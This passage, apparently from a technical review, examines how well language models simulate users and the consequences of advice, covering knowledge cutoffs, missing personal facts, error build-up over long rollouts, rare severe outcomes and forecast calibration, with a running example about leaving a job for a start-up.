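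In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It missed many users who were terse or gave blunt orders, and added unusually friendly and grateful ones. An assistant tested only on these simulated users would rarely encounter people who say almost nothing about their situation.

### Do personas, human data or larger models help?

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to people's, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people and 7% for the original simulator. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

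Huang gave GPT-6 Luna examples of real users' replies, which brought the overall rate of pushback closer to people's. However, the simulated users still didn't push back more after a challenge than after an endorsement. It worked better to tell the simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown, mainly because this stopped simulated users from correcting their own beliefs. They still disputed challenges that the separate model judged incorrect.

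Interviews provide more detail about a particular person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews. The model predicted participants' answers to a social survey about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive for predicting attitudes, but it doesn't show how the same people would act on advice.

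Further training on human records (fine-tuning) has had mixed results. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, scored 0.247 in Mehri and colleagues' coding test, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, it came last of 31, with an index of 46.9. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models struggled to follow complex role-playing instructions. Training on human conversations may therefore help a model simulate ordinary chats but leave it unable to play a person in a detailed situation, which a consequence simulator must do.

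Larger and newer models aren't reliably better either. OpenAI's models improved steadily on the User-Sim Index, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, even though it did well in Mehri and colleagues' test. In that test, larger models did consistently better in two model families, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 70-billion-parameter one.

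Mixing simulators that behave differently helped slightly. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence fell from 0.246 to 0.226 for coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 for writing. Even for coding, the remaining divergence is about eight times the difference between two groups of real users.

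## Facts the simulator does not have

Even a simulator that reproduced the full range of human behaviour would need to know the person's situation. Some facts that decide how a job change turns out are missing from its training data, and others from the person's message.

| Missing facts | In the start-up example | Where they can be found |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | A downturn that began last month | Published sources |
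| Current local facts | Rents near the new office, notice rules, the start-up's bank balance | Partly online, partly from people on the spot |
| Private facts | Savings, health, family, anything the person left out | The person |

Search can fill most of the first gap, because people write about events that affect many others. It can find local facts only if someone has published them. Notice rules are usually online, but the start-up's bank balance isn't, though the person could ask about it before signing. Search won't reveal the person's own savings. Its benefit also depends on what the model can get without it. Search greatly improved Murphy's forecasts on market questions, but switching it off made no detectable difference on dataset questions, where his system still had tools for fetching the data.

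### Where a model's knowledge ends

A language model learns from text that ends at some date, its knowledge cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.11 on questions from before their own cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the models' advantage on the earlier questions came mostly from outcomes that were already in their training text.

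Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge can become sparse long before that date. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped at September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped slightly in February 2023 and then almost to zero in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. The model also refused 47% of questions about the period between the two drops, up from 29% before the first, so the first drop may partly reflect caution.

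The effective cutoff can also vary by subject. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B, and Pęzik and colleagues estimated about October 2023 using news questions. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on US inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. The two tests use different question formats, which may explain some of the gap. The financial test also put GPT-5's cutoff in the third quarter of 2024, matching the stated one, so it doesn't always give early dates.

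One likely cause is that people keep writing about an event for years, so less has been written about recent events when training data ends. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests models on successive versions of software libraries. Scores fell by 4.8 points across versions released before a model's cutoff, and by another 8.3 points after it. The paper attributes the decline to less code using the newer versions having accumulated by training time. A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it.

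Models know little about some subjects, whatever the date. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asks questions that have two answers, found in different sources, and measures how often models recall both. Models recalled both for 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, 12.0% about government and civic matters, and 6.2% about consumer products and services. This doesn't directly test whether a model knows the rent in a particular town, but everyday advice often depends on prices and local rules, which are closest to the two weakest subjects.

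### Old facts that pass for current ones

A model can have learned that something changed and still answer as if it hadn't. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned about the reform. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this rate to as much as 100%.

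Stating today's date in a simulator's standing instructions may not be enough to make it use current facts. When Phan and Nguyen did so with step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, 7 of 8 models never gave only the old province. These follow-up tests used 80 addresses and one run each.

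van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a similar split in small open models. They asked models for the current year, and also had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where "was" or "will" reveals which years the model treats as past. A date in the standing instructions changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by the verb in only 1.7%. A simulator could therefore give the right date and still describe the job market of two years earlier.

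Standard signs of uncertainty also don't reliably reveal outdated facts. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measures such as variation between repeated answers could identify facts that had changed since training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these measures scored 0.49 to 0.57. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.83 to 0.95, so the models did contain some information about which facts were likely to be out of date. The six models had training cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, and newer ones may differ. But if the result holds for a consequence simulator, running it a hundred times won't expose an outdated fact, because the runs will tend to repeat it.

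Pęzik and colleagues give an example in which this could hurt someone. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, but the model cited older, less protective US standards and gave no sign of doubt.

### Six months of savings

Suppose that moving to the start-up succeeds for 60% of people who have six months of savings and 20% of people who don't, and that half of the people who ask have the savings. A simulator that doesn't know which group someone belongs to has to average over both:

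$$0.5\times 60\%+0.5\times 20\%=40\%.$$

The 40% prediction is calibrated over everyone who asks, although no individual's actual chance is 40%. A simulator that silently assumes the user has the savings predicts 60% for everyone. That is correct for people who have the savings, but it is three times the actual chance of 20% for people who don't.

The assumption also changes what an assistant learns. Count a successful move as +1, a failed one as −1 and staying as 0, and suppose that everyone follows the advice:

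| Reply | Savings vary as in reality | Savings always assumed |
|---|---|---|
| "Go" | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Stay" | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about savings, then advise | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the realistic simulator, asking whether the person has savings is the best reply because the assistant can then send only people with savings to the start-up. In the other simulator, the person always answers yes, so asking scores no higher than saying "go" immediately. If the extra question lowers the score even slightly, the assistant learns in training not to ask.

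To get the middle column, the simulator has to draw a new value for the person's savings in each rollout, from the distribution of savings among people who ask. It has to do this before it reads the advice, to avoid the user drift that Lin and colleagues found.

Studies of health advice suggest that private facts often change how a reply is judged. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 real health conversations from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated the replies for safety, first in isolation and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The profiles raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe were rated unsafe for that person. Fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking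 categories to one of the riskiest. The second prompt asked whether the reply was safe for this user, which may have made the ratings stricter. On the other hand, the profiles contained only what people had already told ChatGPT, so they may have left out other relevant facts.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, 2025), an earlier exploratory study, found a similar effect in both finance and health. Once the evaluator knew the circumstances of highly vulnerable users, its safety rating for the same advice fell from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. Including the details that users would realistically disclose did not solve the problem, which fits the partial accounts that patients gave in Bean and colleagues' trial.

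### Noticing that something is missing

Models notice omissions in a request much less often than other flaws. In *RPCBench* (2026), a test of recommendation requests, they noticed missing or ambiguous requirements 10% of the time, compared with 63–77% for other kinds of flaw. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests whether agents meet requirements that users leave unstated, the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of them in 48.3% of scenarios.

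A model may notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models trivia questions with more than one possible meaning. Most models caught 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, they usually did so more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked most often requested clarification for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant documents made them ask even less.

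Newer models look better in a medical test. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations. Four 2026 models still gave a confident answer in 8% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 33% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of cases, as judged by models from other companies. The true rates may be higher, because on a sample of 50 responses the model judges approved 66–84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Most of the cuts that Afrasyab checked also fell in the middle of a word, an obvious sign of missing text that a model doesn't get when someone leaves out their savings. But some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so a confident reply wasn't always a mistake.

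Models also differ in how accurately they report what they don't know. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 always answered that it didn't know facts from after its measured cutoff, while Llama-3.3-70B answered that it knew 22% of them. GPT-5's reports were still unreliable, because it also answered that it didn't know 46% of the earlier facts and then chose the right answer for 75% of those.

Models point out more of the relevant facts they lack when given a list of what might be missing. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, gave five models 30 requests for advice, including one about a job offer. They then added a list of categories marked "unknown", such as health, past attempts and "financial runway" (how long the person's money would last). The average number of relevant unknowns raised per reply roughly doubled, from between 1.8 and 2.6 to between 3.5 and 5.8. Naming the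 categories without marking them unknown did not produce the full effect, nor did saying that facts were unknown without naming the categories.

All of these tests used models as assistants. A simulator is told to produce an outcome, so it may be even less likely to point out that it lacks a fact. It also has to widen its forecast to account for the missing fact, moving from 60% to 40% in the savings example. A model that can ask a good question won't necessarily do this well.

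### Inventing the rest

Models often make up missing details about a person. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a user and six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's flat. Another model judged 35% to 49% of each model's claims about the user to be unsupported. The rate ranged from 27% for the most concrete task to 59% for the most imaginative. Some of the tasks, such as describing the flat, require invention, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary advice.

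In Litvak and Liu's advice scenarios, models invented information in at most 1% of replies when they knew nothing about the person. When they had some personal facts, the rate rose to 3.7–11.7%, and they mentioned fewer unknowns. Mentioning fewer is partly reasonable, since fewer things were unknown. But adding the list of categories to the same facts raised the number mentioned well above its original level, so the models had been overlooking some. A detailed profile of the person with the start-up offer could therefore make a simulator's story more convincing and make it harder to notice that the profile doesn't mention savings.

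A simulator sometimes has to invent a fact, such as a bank balance, for a rollout to continue. This becomes a fault when every rollout gets the same balance, or when the balances don't match those of real people. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients nearly all did the same thing, which suggests that a model may not supply enough variety on its own.

Forbidding a simulator to invent facts can leave it unable to answer questions that a real person could. The user-simulator prompt in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes an instruction to answer only from a hidden description and otherwise say "don't know". This stops the simulated person from making up a savings figure, but real people usually know roughly how much money they have. If the description leaves out savings, asking about them gets no useful answer,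 and training again gives the assistant no incentive to ask.

### What more facts would not settle

Learning about the savings would remove only part of the uncertainty. Let $Y$ be 1 if the move succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $S$ record whether the person has the savings. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{0.24}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S)]}_{0.20}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S])}_{0.04}.$$

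A simulator that predicts 40% for everyone has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and one given information about who has savings scores 0.20. One that predicts as if everyone had savings scores 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Savings determine who should go, but asking about them improves the forecast score by only 0.04, which is small compared with the 0.20 that remains. A developer who looked only at forecast scores could conclude that the question was hardly worth asking.

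Other facts, such as the firm's finances, might reduce the remaining 0.20 further, but probably not to zero. As Murphy notes, even a perfect reasoner with the best available information would sometimes be wrong, because many things are inherently unpredictable. A forecast of 40% doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from missing facts and how much from chance. If the doubt is about the person's savings, the assistant should ask about them, but if it is about chance, the assistant can help the person prepare for failure, for example by finding out whether their old employer would take them back.

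## Errors that build up over a long simulation

A simulator needs to set the person's starting savings only once. But if it follows their move to the start-up month by month, it also has to generate each month's situation from the one it generated before. Suppose it predicts that the firm signs a large customer in month three, when the real firm doesn't. In the simulation, the firm then hires more staff in month four, the person gets a pay rise in month eight, and by month eighteen they are running a team. Each of these later steps follows sensibly from the one before, but they all depend on the wrong prediction in month three.

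The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* predicts each observation from everything that came before it. During training, that history is a record of what really happened, but in a rollout the simulator has generated most of it. Researchers sometimes call this kind of rollout "dreaming" (*Context Compaction for World Models*, 2026).

In the simplest case, a simulator gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent and never corrected. A rollout of $H$ steps is then error-free with probability $p^H$. At 95% accuracy per step, about 60% of ten-step rollouts and 36% of twenty-step rollouts are error-free. Accuracy per step would have to be about 99.5% for 90% of twenty-step rollouts to be error-free.

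### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Rollouts can turn out better than this because many errors don't affect the outcome. If the simulator gets the colour of the new office wrong, the person's career is unaffected. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) distinguishes matching the text of a state from preserving the consequences that matter for action. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026), a planning agent built on GPT-4o-mini completed every task on four benchmarks even though 17.6% of its states were hallucinated.

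Errors can also fade or grow, depending on the process being simulated. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that the simulator adds in one step, and $L$ the most that one step can multiply an error that is already there. After $k$ steps, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a theorem that limits accumulated error, with separate cases for $L$ below, equal to and above 1. Here $L$ is the most that a step can multiply earlier error by, and $\varepsilon$ is the most new error a step can add. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the limit after ten steps is about 2 when $L=0.5$, 10 when $L=1$, and 113 when $L=1.5$. An error about a bad first week in a new job may fade, since most people settle in anyway. An error about a cash shortage at a small firm can grow, because the shortage may drive away staff and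 then customers, which reduces cash further.

A standard result in reinforcement learning, often called the simulation lemma, limits how far such errors can distort the long-run value of a policy:

$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$V$ is the true average of the policy's discounted future benefits, and $\hat V$ is the simulator's estimate of it. As in Liang and colleagues' bound, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest one-step benefits. The one-step error $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the simulator ever puts on the wrong next states. The upper limit on the error in long-run value grows in proportion to $\delta$ and with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because an error can happen at any step, and the other because its effects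 can last through all later steps.

With $\gamma=0.9$, benefits between −1 and 1, and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 9, while true values must lie between −10 and 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 990, which is uninformative because no two values can differ by more than 200. This is a worst case, and the survey *World Models* (2026) describes a related bound that grows only in proportion to the rollout's length. With either kind of bound, developers still have to measure how far a particular simulator drifts.

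### From single steps to whole games

The best-known figure on long text simulations, a less than 1% chance of getting ten steps in a row right, was calculated from accuracy on single steps. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the true state of a text game and an action, and asked for the next state. At best, GPT-4 was right on 59.9% of the steps on which something changed. It did better on the direct effects of actions (up to 77.1%) than on changes that happened on their own (up to 49.7%), such as a cup filling under a running tap. Wang and colleagues got the ten-step figure by calculating $0.599^{10}$. They didn't run any ten-step simulations, so the figure assumes that every error matters and that none is ever corrected.

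In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran whole games. They trained small models on tens of thousands of recorded games, had agents attempt tasks inside the trained models, and then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when acting in the real environment from the start.

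| Environment | One-step accuracy | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventure | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 79.1% | 0.67 |

One-step accuracy did not predict the ratio well. The text adventure had a one-step accuracy of 70.6%, at which only 3% of ten-step rollouts would be free of error, yet its ratio was 0.92. One reason is that the accuracy test required an exact match, so it counted a correct state as an error if the wording differed. The shop did worse because its search results were too varied for the model to predict. The ratio compares only overall success rates, though, so it could be high even if the agents succeeded at different tasks in each case.

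The trained models also drifted more when an agent behaved unlike the one in their training data. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the ratio in the science environment was 0.49 when the trained model had seen only GPT-4o's games, and 0.81 when it had been trained on games from four agents.

All of these environments change only when the agent acts. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders that take effect at the same time. They compared the model's predictions of the fifth board in a sequence when it was given the true fourth board and when it had only its own prediction of the fourth board. A score of 100 means every unit is in the right place.

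| Model | All players' orders given: from true board | From own prediction | One player's orders given: from true board | From own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Diplomacy | 97.9 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 96.4 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.7 | 65.7 | 85.9 | 52.8 |

Training on the game kept errors from building up when the model was given every player's orders, but hardly helped when it had to predict what the other players would do. Career advice is closer to the second case, because the simulator has to predict what the start-up's founders, customers and competitors will decide.

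These results also allow a rough check of the simple formula. Given the true fourth board and all orders, the trained model got the whole fifth board right 69% of the time. For five such steps in a row, the formula gives 15%, and the measured figure was 13%. For GPT-6 Sol, the formula gives 6%, and the measured figure was 0.2%. GPT-6 Sol's shortfall doesn't prove that its errors reinforced each other, because some rounds of Diplomacy are much harder to predict than others.

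### How simulated stories drift

One error in long rollouts is that the simulator stops updating facts. When GPT-4 had to predict an action's effect and the world's response in a single step, it tended to update what the action changed and leave other things as they were. A career simulator with this fault might have someone resign and live without a salary for three months while their savings stay the same.

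A simulation's state can also become contradictory. In ten-round Diplomacy games, GPT-6 Luna was given every order but often failed to keep the board valid to the end. A game engine stops when the board becomes invalid, but a written story about someone's career can continue after giving them two incompatible jobs.

Two rollouts can drift apart even when the true outcomes would be the same, which is a particular problem when comparing two pieces of advice. Ni and colleagues changed one player's orders in ways that did not affect the true next board. GPT-6 Sol still predicted a different board 83% of the time, even when it was given all the orders. Part of this was inconsistency between runs. When the researchers repeated 17 groups of identical prompts, the model's answers all matched in only three groups. A developer who simulates the advice "go" once and "wait" once could easily mistake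 this noise for an effect of the advice.

Some drift makes outcomes look better than they would be in reality. In another of their tests, a player succeeded if it ended ten rounds with at least as many supply centres, the territories that count towards winning, as it had at the start. When GPT-6 Sol simulated the game from only that player's orders, the player succeeded 83.6% of the time. The same orders succeeded 39.8% of the time in the real game, while a player who planned in the real game from the start succeeded 65.0% of the time. Some replayed orders failed because they were illegal on the real board, but that doesn't explain the high success rate in the simulation. When GPT-6 Sol received every player's orders, the success rates were nearly equal (41.0% in the simulation and 41.4% in the real game), so the optimism probably came from how the model filled in the opponents' moves.

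A career simulation would similarly be too optimistic if the simulated employer kept every promise. The simulated customers in earlier comparisons were also too polite and too keen to buy, but those studies didn't test whether characters grow more agreeable as a simulation gets longer. Written stories often end neatly, so a model trained on them may well steer a simulation towards a tidy ending, though a board game can't show how strong that tendency is.

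### Keeping a rollout on track

One remedy is to make the simulator keep an explicit record of the state. In *CivWorldBench*, Li and colleagues had models either fill in a table of intermediate states or write a small simulation program, which they ran 50 times. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the effects of changes better with either method, and best with the program, although this test covered only 30 decision points. Weaker models gained less from the tables. The records also helped identify lucky answers, the 4.7–9.5% of predictions that beat a simple trend forecast at the end but not in between. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, a hybrid planner cut hallucinated states from 17.6% to 3.5% while using about 20% more text. Task success was already 100%, so it couldn't improve.

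Restarting from real states has the largest measured effect. When Li, Wang and colleagues began the online-shop simulation with real search results, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise recommends returning to observed evidence periodically. But someone deciding whether to resign can supply only today's facts, because the real state in month six doesn't exist yet. Developers can instead start many short rollouts from recorded points in other people's careers, which also serves as a safeguard in training. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a short rollout leaves out whatever happens after it stops. For example, even a reliable six-month simulation would miss a start-up's failure in month fourteen.

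Developers can also skip the intermediate steps and ask for the end result. Ni and colleagues tested this on the prediction market Polymarket by having models forecast whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours. The models received one trader's orders in advance. The step-by-step version also received real trading activity every hour, which gave it an advantage.

| Model | Hour by hour | Directly |
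|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on market data | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.8% | 43.2% |

With only 500 forecasts, the trained model's two-point gain could be due to chance. GPT-6 Luna did badly because it predicted no change in 34% of its direct forecasts, when only 3.6% of prices stayed the same. Direct prediction has done better elsewhere. *World Models* cites a system that predicts many steps at once and scored 44% higher than one-step models at controlling simulated robots. Vivalt's accurate forecasts of economics experiments also came from asking for the effect directly. However, a direct forecast gives the evaluator no story of the intermediate events to check.

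### Misreading a correct simulation

Researchers have tested how the length of a simulation affects agents that operate websites and desktop software. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, which simulates several possible actions before choosing one. For each action, it predicts how the page will change, picks a likely next action, and repeats this to a set depth. *R-WoM* (2025) added written tutorials to the simulation and varied the depth from one to four steps. WebDreamer's success rate declined beyond two steps, while the version with tutorials improved up to three.

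Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether any benefit came from the simulation itself in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*. They also replaced the simulated outcomes with real ones by trying each action on a copy of the computer and showing the agent screenshots of the results. The table gives success rates on 360 desktop tasks for agents built on Qwen3-VL-32B.

| What the agent saw before choosing | No look-ahead | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
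|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer's predictions, no tutorial | 47.4% | 47.0% | 47.5% | – |
| R-WoM's predictions, no tutorial | 47.4% | 48.2% | 49.4% | – |
| Real screenshots, no tutorial | 47.4% | 46.8% | 50.6% | – |
| R-WoM's predictions, with tutorial | 57.4% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| Real screenshots, with tutorial | 57.4% | 57.5% | 57.7% | 58.0% |

The tutorial helped much more than any look-ahead. When the agent had the tutorial, predicted futures didn't help at any depth, and even perfect ones made no significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues used another model to sort 2,116 failures that occurred despite real screenshots. Most often, the agent had treated a task as finished when it wasn't. The next most common fault was failing to tell which possible futures made progress, which often led the agent to repeat an action that had already failed.

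An earlier study, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026), found that access to a simulator could make agents less successful. Nine models did tasks such as navigation and moving objects, and could try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator in almost every task, had the biggest fall, from 35% to 27%. Agents got stuck planning repeatedly without acting, or misinterpreted the simulator's output. Requiring them to simulate before every action lowered success further.

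Agents that consulted the simulator more often also failed more often, though harder tasks may have caused both. The models tested are now old, but Nguyen and colleagues' November 2026 study found similar faults, which suggests that the problem persists. An evaluator judging career advice could likewise mistake a signed contract for a success when the simulated firm is already running out of money.

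Qian and colleagues found that agents tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made, which could reinforce a wrong guess. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. For the person with the start-up offer, that would mean simulating both staying and leaving with equal care.

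## Overconfidence and rare severe outcomes

Comparing simulated futures works only if the outcome that should decide the matter turns up in the simulation. Suppose the person with the start-up offer asks whether to skip health insurance for the two months between jobs. Skipping it saves 1 unit of money with probability 0.995, and costs 400 units in hospital bills with probability 0.005. The expected value is

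$$0.995\times 1-0.005\times 400=-1.005,$$

so the person should buy the insurance. But the chance that ten independent rollouts all miss the hospital bill is $0.995^{10}$, or 95%. The average result is then +1, and skipping insurance looks like free money. In the remaining 5% of cases, at least one rollout includes the bill and the average is −39.1 or lower. These errors balance out over many sets of rollouts, but almost every single set gives the wrong advice. A developer would need 598 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the bill even once.

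Preference comparisons make this worse. If "buy it" is worth 0, "skip it" wins 95% of comparisons when each is based on ten rollouts. Under the standard model behind RLHF, that win rate gives "skip it" a reward about 3 points higher, because the comparisons record which reply won but not the size of the rare loss. An algorithm that averages the raw scores avoids this bias, though its estimates will jump whenever the rare loss appears in a rollout.

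A simulator can also get the decision wrong with unlimited rollouts if it underestimates the chance of a rare loss. Skipping insurance is worthwhile only if the chance of the bill is below 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. If the true chance is 0.5%, a simulator that puts it at 0.05% wrongly predicts an average gain of 0.8 from skipping, yet its expected Brier score is only 0.4% worse than that of a simulator with the correct probability. Good overall accuracy in forecasting tournaments is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle this kind of question.

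### Outcomes that the model never draws

More rollouts help only if a simulator produces outcomes at about the rates it estimates for them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose one of five options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Over 200 separate calls, it chose the 40% option essentially every time, although the 5% option should have come up about ten times.

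The same model could describe such distributions almost perfectly in a single call, but that is a weak test because the prompt had already stated the probabilities. A test on 100 American survey questions is more convincing because the model had to supply the probabilities itself. GPT-4o put 46% of the probability on the wrong answers when it simulated 100 people one at a time, and 22% when it estimated the whole distribution in one call. Jang and colleagues link the fault to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In one model family, OLMo 2, the sampling error grew at every stage of that training.

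Sampling can also produce severe outcomes too often. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. A simulator with this fault would predict hospital stays for about two in three uninsured people. Rewarding the model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalising it for those it produced too often reduced the figure to 0.041, still about eight times the correct probability.

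### Stated probabilities near 0% and 100%

Developers can ask a model for a probability directly instead of sampling, but that probability then has to be accurate near 0% and 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models without a search tool to forecast 300 events from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 of the events a chance below 10%. These forecasts averaged 5.4%, but seven of the events (19.4%) happened. Its forecasts above 90% averaged 94.6% and came true 70% of the time, though there were only 20 of them.

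Nel also reports that GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration of the five models. But only one of its 300 forecasts was below 50%, so it probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes". The result therefore isn't good evidence about how extended reasoning affects calibration.

Some models' extreme forecasts are much more reliable. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 1,367 events and reports that OpenAI's o3 was almost always right about those it rated less than 10% or more than 90% likely. The best and worst models differed most in these two ranges. The models received news articles, which may explain part of the contrast with Nel's results.

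Others are too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that models pull their forecasts towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Even when an outcome was certain, models often forecast 95% to allow for something unexpected. This overstates the risk of unlikely events. The paper's system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, corrects for it with Platt scaling, which here moves every forecast further from 50%.

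Such a correction can improve the average score and still lead to the wrong decision about a rare harm. Suppose, for illustration, that it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1.5. A forecast of 15% would become about 7%, which may well be more accurate. But a correct forecast of 0.5% would become 0.036%, and the estimated value of skipping insurance would rise from −1 to nearly +0.9.

A test of a few hundred or a few thousand events can't check probabilities this small. If a thousand events are each forecast at 0.5%, about five should happen, and if the true rate is 0.25%, two or three should. Either rate could easily produce four by chance. Being right about events "below 10%" shows even less, since that range includes both a 5% risk and a 0.05% risk.

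### Ranges for quantities

Many consequences are amounts, such as a hospital bill or next year's income. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about future quantities, asking for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The models could search a collection of news articles. The ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, 61.5%. The ranges missed more often as the true values got larger. For most models, they contained over 80% of values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

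An earlier test, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), asked models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges 64%, so the shortfall grew when the researchers asked for more confidence. Asking this model for a worst case at 99% instead of 90% would have added almost no protection. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models consider only part of the range of possible values and leave out the extremes. That would explain the pattern, but the experiments don't show it directly.

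*LEAF* (2026) describes a similar neglect of extremes when frontier models made long-term forecasts of mid-sized companies' share prices. The models avoided predicting strong rises or falls, although these were common, and often did worse than random guessing.

More capable models can make the opposite mistake when something has been growing quickly. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models on simulated epidemics. The models saw the rising phase and forecast a range for later infections, but a public-health intervention then reversed the growth. The more capable models made worse forecasts because they extended the growth further and set the top of the range too high. When the growth was linear and a similar drop followed, the more capable models did better than weaker ones. Real data on COVID-19, measles, American house prices and hyperinflation showed the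 same pattern.

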